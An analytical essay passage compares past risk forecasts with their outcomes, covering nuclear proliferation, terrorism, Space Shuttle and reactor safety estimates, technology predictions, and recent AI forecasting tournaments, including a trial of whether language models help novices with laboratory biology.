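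In 1966, an American intelligence estimate named India as the only additional country in a position to build a bomb over the next several years. The same year, the British writer Leonard Beaton suggested that there could be 32 nuclear states by 1995. Beaton had co-written one of the more optimistic books on the subject four years earlier, before China tested a bomb. Events could sway intelligence analysts too. In 1975, a year after India's first test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) listed ten more countries with the potential and the incentives to develop nuclear explosives. Two of them, Pakistan and South Africa, went on to build weapons.

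Yusuf calculates that if every country that was ever a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers when he wrote. There were nine, as there are today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

Some forecasts were too optimistic. In 1946 American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By 1948 it thought mid-1953 the most likely date, and it repeated that estimate in a report issued five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949. Yusuf lists seven predictions of when the Soviet Union, China and India would first test a bomb. Three gave dates that were too late, two were right and two were too early, so the list shows little sign of a pessimistic bias. But such a list can include only countries that went on to test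 a bomb, and the pessimistic forecasts were mostly about countries that never did.

Forecasts of arsenal sizes were often too high as well. In 1957 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four. The main exception was medium-range bombers and missiles, which the Americans underestimated.

Yusuf's review has the weaknesses of most collections of forecasts. He describes the literature without sampling it by a fixed rule, so his claim that most forecasts were too pessimistic is a judgement rather than a count. Few of the forecasts came with probabilities. Many were about which countries *could* build a bomb, and such a forecast can be correct even if the country chose not to build one.

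President John F. Kennedy made the most famous of these forecasts in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons and he was seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union to end nuclear tests. Without an agreement, he said, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*Following are some highlights from President Kennedy's news conference this evening*). Yusuf reports the forecast as 15 to 25 *new* nuclear states by the 1970s and leaves out the condition. By 1975 there were seven nuclear powers at most, counting Israel and India. But the partial test ban followed within five months of the press conference, so Kennedy's figures, like C. P. Snow's prediction, are better read as a warning than as a failed forecast.

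A month earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told him privately that at least eight more countries might have the bomb within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel seem to have built one in that time. India tested a bomb a year after the decade ended, and South Africa built several in the 1980s and later dismantled them. Four of the eight countries did eventually build the bomb, but McNamara had expected it to spread faster and to more of them.

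### Why the bomb spread so slowly

Yusuf's main explanation is that forecasters focused on whether a country could build a bomb and paid too little attention to whether it wanted one. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technology and industry to identify 12 countries that could produce nuclear weapons within five years. Only three of them, France, China and India, ever did, and France had already tested its first bomb that February. The British politician Denis Healey wrote that year that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to build atomic weapons once it could.

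Forecasters who considered governments' motives were more accurate. A 1960 intelligence estimate listed Italy, Norway, Switzerland, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia and Belgium as countries that would be able to build a bomb but showed no interest in doing so, and none of them has built one. This supports Yusuf's explanation, because these forecasters had much the same technical facts as those who were less accurate.

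The forecasters may instead have been right about the danger, and their alarm may have helped to prevent it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The United States also promised to defend its allies, which reduced their need for nuclear weapons of their own. If so, the forecasts were at least partly self-defeating.

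There is good evidence that guarantees and pressure mattered. The 1960 estimate predicted that European countries would hold back as long as they could rely on American protection. West Germany, Italy and Japan had that protection and did not build the bomb, while Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had no guarantee they trusted, did. South Korea and Taiwan, both on the CIA's 1975 list, gave up secret weapons work under American pressure. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had enough warheads on their territory to rank third, fourth and eighth in the world. Lugar reports that all three gave them up with help from the Nunn-Lugar programme.

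It is harder to show that alarm about proliferation produced these policies. The United States founded NATO with Canada and its European allies in 1949 mainly to deter the Soviet Union, not to stop members from building nuclear weapons. The evidence is stronger for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yusuf thinks the Kennedy and Johnson administrations may well have pursued arms control because intelligence analysts repeatedly reported that such agreements could slow proliferation. But alarm could also make matters worse, as when an exaggerated assessment of Soviet strength in 1950 helped persuade President Harry Truman to build up American forces. At other times governments ignored the forecasts. American officials cast doubt on their promises to defend allies even though analysts said those promises kept the allies from building bombs.

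Several countries fit neither explanation neatly. Britain and France built nuclear weapons although they were members of NATO. Sweden and Switzerland decided against them although they had no formal American guarantee. Swedish scientists did serious work towards a bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, although Yusuf says that none of the European countries that stayed out even started a weapons programme. Sweden had some desire for a bomb that later faded, so forecasters who put it on their lists had not simply mistaken ability for desire.

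The dates of the forecasts help to separate the explanations. Someone writing in 1960 might have failed to foresee the treaty, but both the treaty and the alliances were already in place when the CIA's analysts made their forecast in 1975 and Lugar's experts made theirs in 2005. If those policies are what held the numbers down, the later forecasters underestimated how well the response would work or how long it would last. In the formula for a forecast, their error was in the chance of harm *given* a response, not in the chance of a response.

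Both explanations are probably partly right. Much of the error in the early lists of countries seems to have come from neglecting motives, and more of the later error from underrating restraints. Nobody has shown how much each contributed, so we can't use the proliferation record to determine how large a correction for institutional response should be.

### Two forecasts of mass-casualty attacks

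Yusuf thought that by 2009 discussion of nuclear terrorism was repeating the old confusion between what people could do and what they would do. Analysts in the 1970s had been calmer. Brian Jenkins of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued in 1975 that extreme acts of nuclear terrorism were unlikely, and so far he has been right.

In December 2008 a commission set up by the US Congress concluded in its report, *World at Risk*, that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted decisively and with great urgency. The commission thought terrorists were more likely to use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

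No attack of the kind the commission feared took place. In April 2013, American prosecutors charged one of the Boston Marathon bombers with using a weapon of mass destruction, but US law defines that term so broadly that it covers pressure-cooker bombs, which the commission did not mean.

The commission's own grades make it difficult to defend the conditional forecast by saying that the world acted in time. In January 2010, the commission gave the US government a failing grade for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. Other grades were better, and four years of the forecast period remained, so it is hard to judge whether the condition was met. But if the response to the threat was as inadequate as the commission thought, it can't explain much of the absence of an attack.

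In the early 2000s, the British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" (an accident with the same effect as an attack) would cause a million casualties in a single event within a six-month period starting no later than the end of 2020. He wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that he hoped to lose a bet on this prediction but did not expect to, which implies that he put the probability above one half. The psychologist Steven Pinker later took the other side of the bet for $400.

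Covid-19 then killed more than a million people in the second half of 2020 alone, which settled the casualty count but left a dispute over where the virus came from. Pinker wins if it passed to people from animals without any help from a laboratory, and Rees wins if it escaped during research in Wuhan. Many virologists favour an animal origin, while American intelligence agencies have reached opposing conclusions, mostly with low confidence.

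A researcher who scores forecasts would normally, and reasonably, set the bet aside as undecided. But Ghouta and Covid-19 are the two events that come closest to fulfilling the forecasts of attacks and accidents described here. If the researcher codes Ghouta as a miss because of one word and leaves out Covid-19 because nobody can settle its cause, the pessimists will appear to have always been wrong.

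## How optimistic forecasts and assurances of safety turned out

Forecasters who worried about weapons mostly expected more attacks and more nuclear states than there turned out to be. People who build, run or regulate a dangerous technology have tended to underestimate its risks. The American Space Shuttle and commercial nuclear reactors are good cases to check because, in both, people in charge estimated the risk numerically, and we can compare their estimates with the accidents that followed.

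### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Space Shuttle from 1981 to 2011. In January 1986, *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, compared risk estimates from within NASA. Working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that at management's rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

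NASA flew 135 space shuttle missions and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million if management's estimate of the risk had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate had been right.

The engineers' estimate fits the Shuttle's whole record well partly because flights became safer after they gave it, and perhaps also because the early flights were lucky. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned from 30 years of flying to recalculate the risk of earlier flights. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper's account of NASA's hindsight figures, which put the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with the loss of *Challenger*. So the engineers were about ten times too optimistic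 about the Shuttle as it was then.

Risk estimates made in hindsight can also be too high, because a model built after two accidents will give a high probability to accidents of those two kinds. NASA completed the first 24 flights without a loss, which had only about a 7% chance of happening at the recalculated odds. The true early risk may therefore have been lower than 1 in 10, though still far above 1 in 100,000.

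It is less clear what management believed. *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, cites a NASA official who said the agency's estimate of the risk before *Challenger* was 1 in 10,000. *How risky is the Artemis 2 astronaut launch to the moon?* (Wall, 2026) quotes NASA's inspector general, who wrote that managers thought they were operating at 1 in 100. If the recalculation is right, even that figure, the highest of the three, was ten times too low for the early flights.

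Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the Shuttle's first 25 flights. It fell in steps after NASA learned from the accidents what to fix, and ended almost ten times lower than it began. But it rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the external fuel tank and more debris hit the orbiter, according to Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*.

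### Nuclear reactors

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed, full-scale calculation of the risk from nuclear power plants. It put the chance of an accident that melts the reactor's core at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Benjamin and colleagues estimate that by 2014 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. That is one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate.

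| Estimate | Accidents expected | Accidents that happened | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle management: 1 in 100,000 per flight | 0.001 | 2 | One in a million |
| Shuttle engineers: 1 in 100 per flight | 1.4 | 2 | 39% |
| Reactor Safety Study: 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year | 0.75 | 3 | 4% |

A result with a 4% chance is suspicious, but it is not damning in the way that one in a million is. (Every further year without a core melt also adds about 400 reactor-years. Twelve such years would bring the observed rate down to about 1 in 6,600, still three times the prediction.)

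Analysts disagree on how to count reactor accidents. Fukushima was one disaster, but three of its reactors melted down, so *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a range of three to five core-damage events. Five events in 15,000 reactor-years would be a rate of one per 3,000 reactor-years. The broadest counts reach eight events. Rose and Sweeting estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years, but they had to rely on lists compiled by the *Guardian* and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents.

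It also matters which reactors are counted. The Reactor Safety Study covered American plants, and Chernobyl was a Soviet design that no American utility ran. The risk analyst George Apostolakis calls it "invalid" to treat different plants as interchangeable. The estimates he collected for individual American plants range from about 1 in 290,000 to 1 in 7,700 per reactor-year and average 1 in 21,000, almost exactly the 1975 figure. But these are all calculations, so they can't confirm one another the way operating experience could.

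American experience alone doesn't show whether the 1975 estimate was right. Apostolakis counts 3,839 reactor-years for American light-water reactors (the type cooled by ordinary water), during which one reactor melted, at Three Mile Island. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 17%, so the American record is compatible with the estimate and also with a risk several times higher. Leaving out Fukushima is harder to justify, because its reactors followed an American design that US utilities also used.

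The third dispute is whether operators learned from the early accidents, and three accidents are too few to settle it. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of 1 in 2,000, and only Fukushima happened in the 11,000 that followed. This pattern suggests that operators learned, but even if the risk had never changed, there would have been an 18% chance of at least two of the three accidents falling that early. If operators did learn, an average over the whole period overstates today's risk and understates the risk in 1975. Benjamin and colleagues think they did, and conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's figure. Rose and Sweeting tested statistically for learning and found little or none, depending on which list they used.

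Some defenders of the study were far too sure of it. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper named after the study's report number, compared the study's core-melt estimate with the record of American, foreign and US Navy reactors and concluded that the estimate could not be too low. The paper appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident. By then the world's commercial reactors had run for fewer than 4,000 reactor-years, far too few to rule out a core-melt risk of, say, 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

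Critics put the risks much higher than official analyses do. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* used a database of 99 nuclear incidents and concluded that official analyses underestimate the frequency of incidents costing over a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) notes that almost all statistical studies of past accidents find the calculated risks much too low. Because these studies draw on many of the same accidents, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

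### Why the estimates came out low

Engineers usually calculate such risks with fault trees or similar methods. They start from the disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, such as a broken pipe together with a pump that doesn't start. They multiply the probabilities within each combination, allowing for any dependence between the failures, and then add up the combinations:

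P(disaster) ≈ P(combination 1) + P(combination 2) + … + P(combination *n*)

A combination that nobody thought of adds nothing to this sum. Errors in the individual probabilities may go either way and partly cancel out, but leaving out a combination can only make the total too low. Honest and competent analysts can therefore produce biased estimates. In sleepwalk bias, by contrast, the omission makes the figure too high.

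The accidents fit this explanation well. At Three Mile Island, the operators couldn't tell from the control room instruments what was happening, and the Reactor Safety Study had not included this problem as a possible cause of emergency cooling failure. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions, whereas the risk analyses of the time dealt mainly with people failing to take necessary ones. Both Shuttles were lost to interactions between parts that were not supposed to affect each other. Hot gas leaking from a booster rocket destroyed *Challenger*'s fuel tank, and a piece of foam from *Columbia*'s fuel tank broke the Shuttle's wing.

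Fault trees can also miss common causes, which are single events that disable several safeguards at once. Suppose a plant has two backup pumps, each of which fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. But if just 5% of the failures come from something that stops both pumps, such as a flood in the room they share, both fail about once in 20,000 attempts. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. Analysts try to include common causes, but they can only include the ones they think of.

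Cross and Vesely explain in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* that new rockets fail more often than predicted because risk models typically describe a mature rocket, whose early faults engineers have already found and fixed. Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure the gap by comparing the total early risk with the part that came from known dangers. The total was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, five times for the Shuttle just before *Challenger*, and three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket had hardly any gap. It was based on the Thor, an older rocket that had failed in half of its first-year launches, and designers had replaced many of the unreliable parts by the time Delta flew.

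Benjamin and colleagues suggest that designers of a new system should assume the total risk is two to ten times what they calculated, depending on how novel the system is, how rushed the work is and how much priority management gives to safety. This is one of the few worked-out corrections for bias in any field. However, it is based mostly on spaceflight, and for rockets they inferred the "known" risk from how failure rates fell over time rather than from predictions made in advance.

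Omissions can't explain management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, since the relevant type of failure was already on record. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type that destroyed *Challenger*, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets, and that careful work might get the risk below 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Jones, in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, describes a study for NASA that found a failure rate of about 1 in 40 for such boosters. NASA set this aside and "decided to assume" 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Officials argued that the record of unmanned rockets did not apply because the Shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it should be.

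NASA had a strong interest in a low estimate of the Shuttle's risk. According to Jones, the Shuttle was unpopular, its existence was often in danger, and the agency exaggerated how often it would fly and how much money it would save. Estimates of the risk of main engine failure also suggest that interests mattered. An independent consultant put the risk at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. The consultant's estimate may have been too high, because NASA never lost a Shuttle to its main engines. If the consultant's figures had held for all 135 flights, the chance of that would have been 7–26%.

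People with a strong interest in an assurance of safety can still sincerely believe it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose work Jones summarises, at first expected to find misconduct behind the *Challenger* launch but concluded that managers had followed the rules and sincerely believed the risk acceptable. On earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster's joints, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. When the gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius, officials spoke of "a safety factor of three", because a ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. The erosion was evidence of a design fault rather than a safety margin, as a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge would be.

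Jones traces NASA's overconfidence to the Apollo moon programme of the 1960s. A NASA risk analysis gave Apollo a less than 5% chance of success. The agency's head feared that such numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. Apollo then landed six crews on the Moon and lost nobody in space, and NASA concluded that such calculations were too pessimistic. Jones thinks Apollo succeeded largely because its engineers were frightened and took extraordinary care. If so, the forecast helped prevent the failure it predicted, and NASA drew the wrong lesson and designed the Shuttle accordingly. This is one engineer's interpretation, and the 5% may simply have been a bad estimate. But it shows how discounting pessimistic forecasts could lead to another accident if earlier ones failed because people acted on them.

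### Forecasts of what people will invent

Forecasters are also often too optimistic about how soon new technologies will arrive. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, relies on a later assessment of the list by Richard Albright. Eight experts independently rated each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay".

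About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best-rated included the widespread use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95 of the innovations to happen. He supports this with a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five", or between 17% and 83% likely. Everything on the main list should then have been more than 83% likely. On that reading, they were badly overconfident. He concedes that many of the forecasts were vague and that nobody asked other experts in 1967 about the same list, so it is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were.

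The programmer Dan Luu scored the predictions of individual futurists. To avoid choosing them by their results, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked for people whose predictions were old enough to check. Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others, such as Alvin Toffler, had been too vague to score. Everyone he scored from the list did badly, so Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters, including the programmer Steve Yegge (50%) and the economist Bryan Caplan (100%). Because he chose this second group for their past success, they can illustrate what good forecasters do, but they can't be used to estimate how common good forecasters are.

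Kurzweil's admirers credit him with a hit rate of 86%, but Luu got 7% from the same list of predictions. Such a large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the grader, and Luu graded alone, while Albright had a panel. Cautious forecasters also tend to get higher hit rates. Caplan's perfect score came mostly from making very conservative predictions and betting against rash ones. Kurzweil was much bolder, and predicted in 2001 that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. He based this on a current rise of almost half a year per year, but the actual figure was 0.3 worldwide and 0.2 in the United States.

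None of this tells us much about catastrophes. Kahn, Wiener and the futurists were mostly predicting what people would invent, not what harm it would do. If anything, their mistakes suggest that some forecasts of disaster will be too gloomy, because a dangerous technology that arrives late, or never, does its damage late or never. Someone can be too optimistic about how fast a technology will develop and for that very reason too pessimistic about the danger. (How far this applies to AI depends on how forecasts of AI progress have turned out.)

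### Who forecasts, and what they forecast

The Shuttle and reactor estimates differ from the weapons forecasts in who made them and what those people stood to gain. NASA's managers needed a safe Shuttle to keep their programme going. Many of the weapons forecasters were outside experts with no such stake, although their critics say they had an interest in making their own subject seem important. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) advises anyone collecting forecasts to ask who would benefit or suffer most from the technology, which seems a sensible question about both assurances and alarms.

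The two sets of forecasts also concern different kinds of event. Accidents in a running system happen without anyone wanting them, and given enough flights or reactor-years, a fault that nobody listed will occur. The engineers assumed too readily that their list of possible faults was complete. A nuclear attack or a weapons programme happens only if people want it and stay determined, and other governments can threaten them, reassure them or buy them off. Many weapons forecasters were too quick to assume that people would do whatever they were able to do.

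The operators were forecasting accidents and the outsiders were mostly forecasting deliberate acts, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the forecaster and how much from the event. The Air Force, which did not run the Shuttle programme, put the boosters' failure rate at around 1 in 100 when NASA was assuming 1 in 1,000 or less, so having less at stake seems to have helped. But Benjamin and colleagues think that even a careful risk analysis just before *Challenger* would have come out five times too low, so having less at stake is not enough. Both the forecaster and the type of event give reason to suspect that an operator's assurance against accidents in a new system understates the risk, and that an outside expert's alarm about an attack overstates it. When an operator plays down deliberate misuse, or an outsider predicts an accident, one of these reasons suggests the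 risk is understated and the other that it is overstated, and the cases here are too few to show which is stronger.

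## How forecasts about AI have turned out so far

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can score the forecasts that matter most. How to judge them without an outcome is a separate problem. But we can now check some forecasts of the steps that would come before a catastrophe, such as how quickly AI systems improve and how much they help an untrained person do something dangerous.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

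Between June and October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, asked 169 people to estimate the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The other 89 were experts on these and related subjects. Participants first answered alone. They then compared arguments with others from their own group, joined a mixed team of experts and superforecasters, and finally read another team's reasoning. The institute offered money for accurate forecasts and for persuading others.

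According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance that a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years by 2100, and a 6% chance that humans would go extinct by then. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

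Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between participants' forecasts. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will come soon enough to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

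Neither group's median is a reliable measure of what its profession thinks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Roughly half the experts dropped out, as did a fifth of the superforecasters. The wording of the questions may also have affected the estimates. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds ("1 in…") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would affect the tournament's participants less, because they had more practice with probabilities or had already formed a view. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the difference between the two medians, 3% and 0.38%.

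### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to four AI results that came about:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
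| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

It is safer to treat the four results in the table as one big surprise than as four, because the same rapid improvement in language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) lay behind all of them. If the results had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they were bound to happen together, the joint chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which is 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts.

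The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

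Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended current trends. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. On AI, assuming no change would have failed badly. Which forecaster looks best therefore depends on the mix of questions, and a record built mostly on subjects where little changed is weak evidence of accuracy on a fast-moving one.

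The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how worried they were about the risks to 2100. The experts predicted AI test results more accurately, which counts in their favour. But that doesn't show whether 3% or 0.38% is closer to the truth, since someone can foresee capable AI and still be wrong about what it will do.

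### Who underestimated AI progress

People who already expected fast AI progress made better forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the survey forecasts of 421 people, most of whom had worked on or studied AI. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

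| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
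| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The test scores are close, with errors in both directions, though some respondents had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced a model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The last two rows are further off. Forecasters who were more bullish than almost anyone still expected only about half the revenue. They also expected more public concern than there was, which is the reverse of sleepwalk bias. (The survey question is a demanding one. A person can worry about AI a good deal and still think inflation is the bigger problem.)

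Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reached a similar conclusion about the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. The main exceptions were the leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked well. These leaders have an interest in making their products sound impressive, as NASA's managers had in making the Shuttle sound safe, but the AI leaders' forecasts were more accurate than those of most outsiders.

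Forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 still lagged behind progress in AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The median expert gave a 60% chance that, by 2040, AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of problems in mathematics. An AI-assisted proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, came in November 2026. This is consistent with the 60% forecast, but few people can have expected a proof so soon.

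In another round, which opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model from Anthropic.

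Superforecasters may have misjudged progress in their own field as well. In early 2026 they expected AI to overtake them on a forecasting benchmark by 2028, although Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the published summary of their answers left out much of the nuance. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI had probably matched them by July. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but had written a year earlier that such systems couldn't compete with the best humans.

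### A laboratory trial

Language models' high scores on biology tests have led many people to fear that the models could help a novice make a biological weapon. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit, tested one part of that fear in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks resembling those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Half the participants could use the internet but no language models, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

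The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) did so.

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, found that the median forecaster expected 27% of participants to succeed with models and 12% without. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 16% and 8%. Virologists, who knew most about the work, were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. But the groups were small, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

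Chance is very unlikely to explain the main error. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the probability of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. Chance is a more plausible explanation for the error in the forecast for the internet group, since a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

It is less certain that forecasters overestimated how much the models *help*. They expected models to multiply the success rate by 2.25, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect of that size. Its results are compatible with models making success anywhere from much less likely to 2.6 times as likely. The trial also showed signs of a modest benefit. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%) and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate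 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, though they couldn't rule out no effect.

The participants' experience suggests two reasons the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, probably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models also often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and a novice would have trouble noticing these errors.

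Models helped novices much more with computer-based problems than with lab work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four problem sets where the two were compared. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. A forecaster who used results like these to predict success in the lab would have made much the same mistake as the panel.

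Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told the forecasters the trial's result and asked again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, one that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This drop is small in absolute terms, though it is a third of the original figure. It seems reasonable because the trial covered the models of mid-2025, not those of 2028, and a laboratory accident could cause such an outbreak without AI.

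Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with newer models. The forecasters' median prediction was that 7% of people with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They said they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without. The forecasters overestimated the models at first and may now be underestimating them.

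### From test scores to harm

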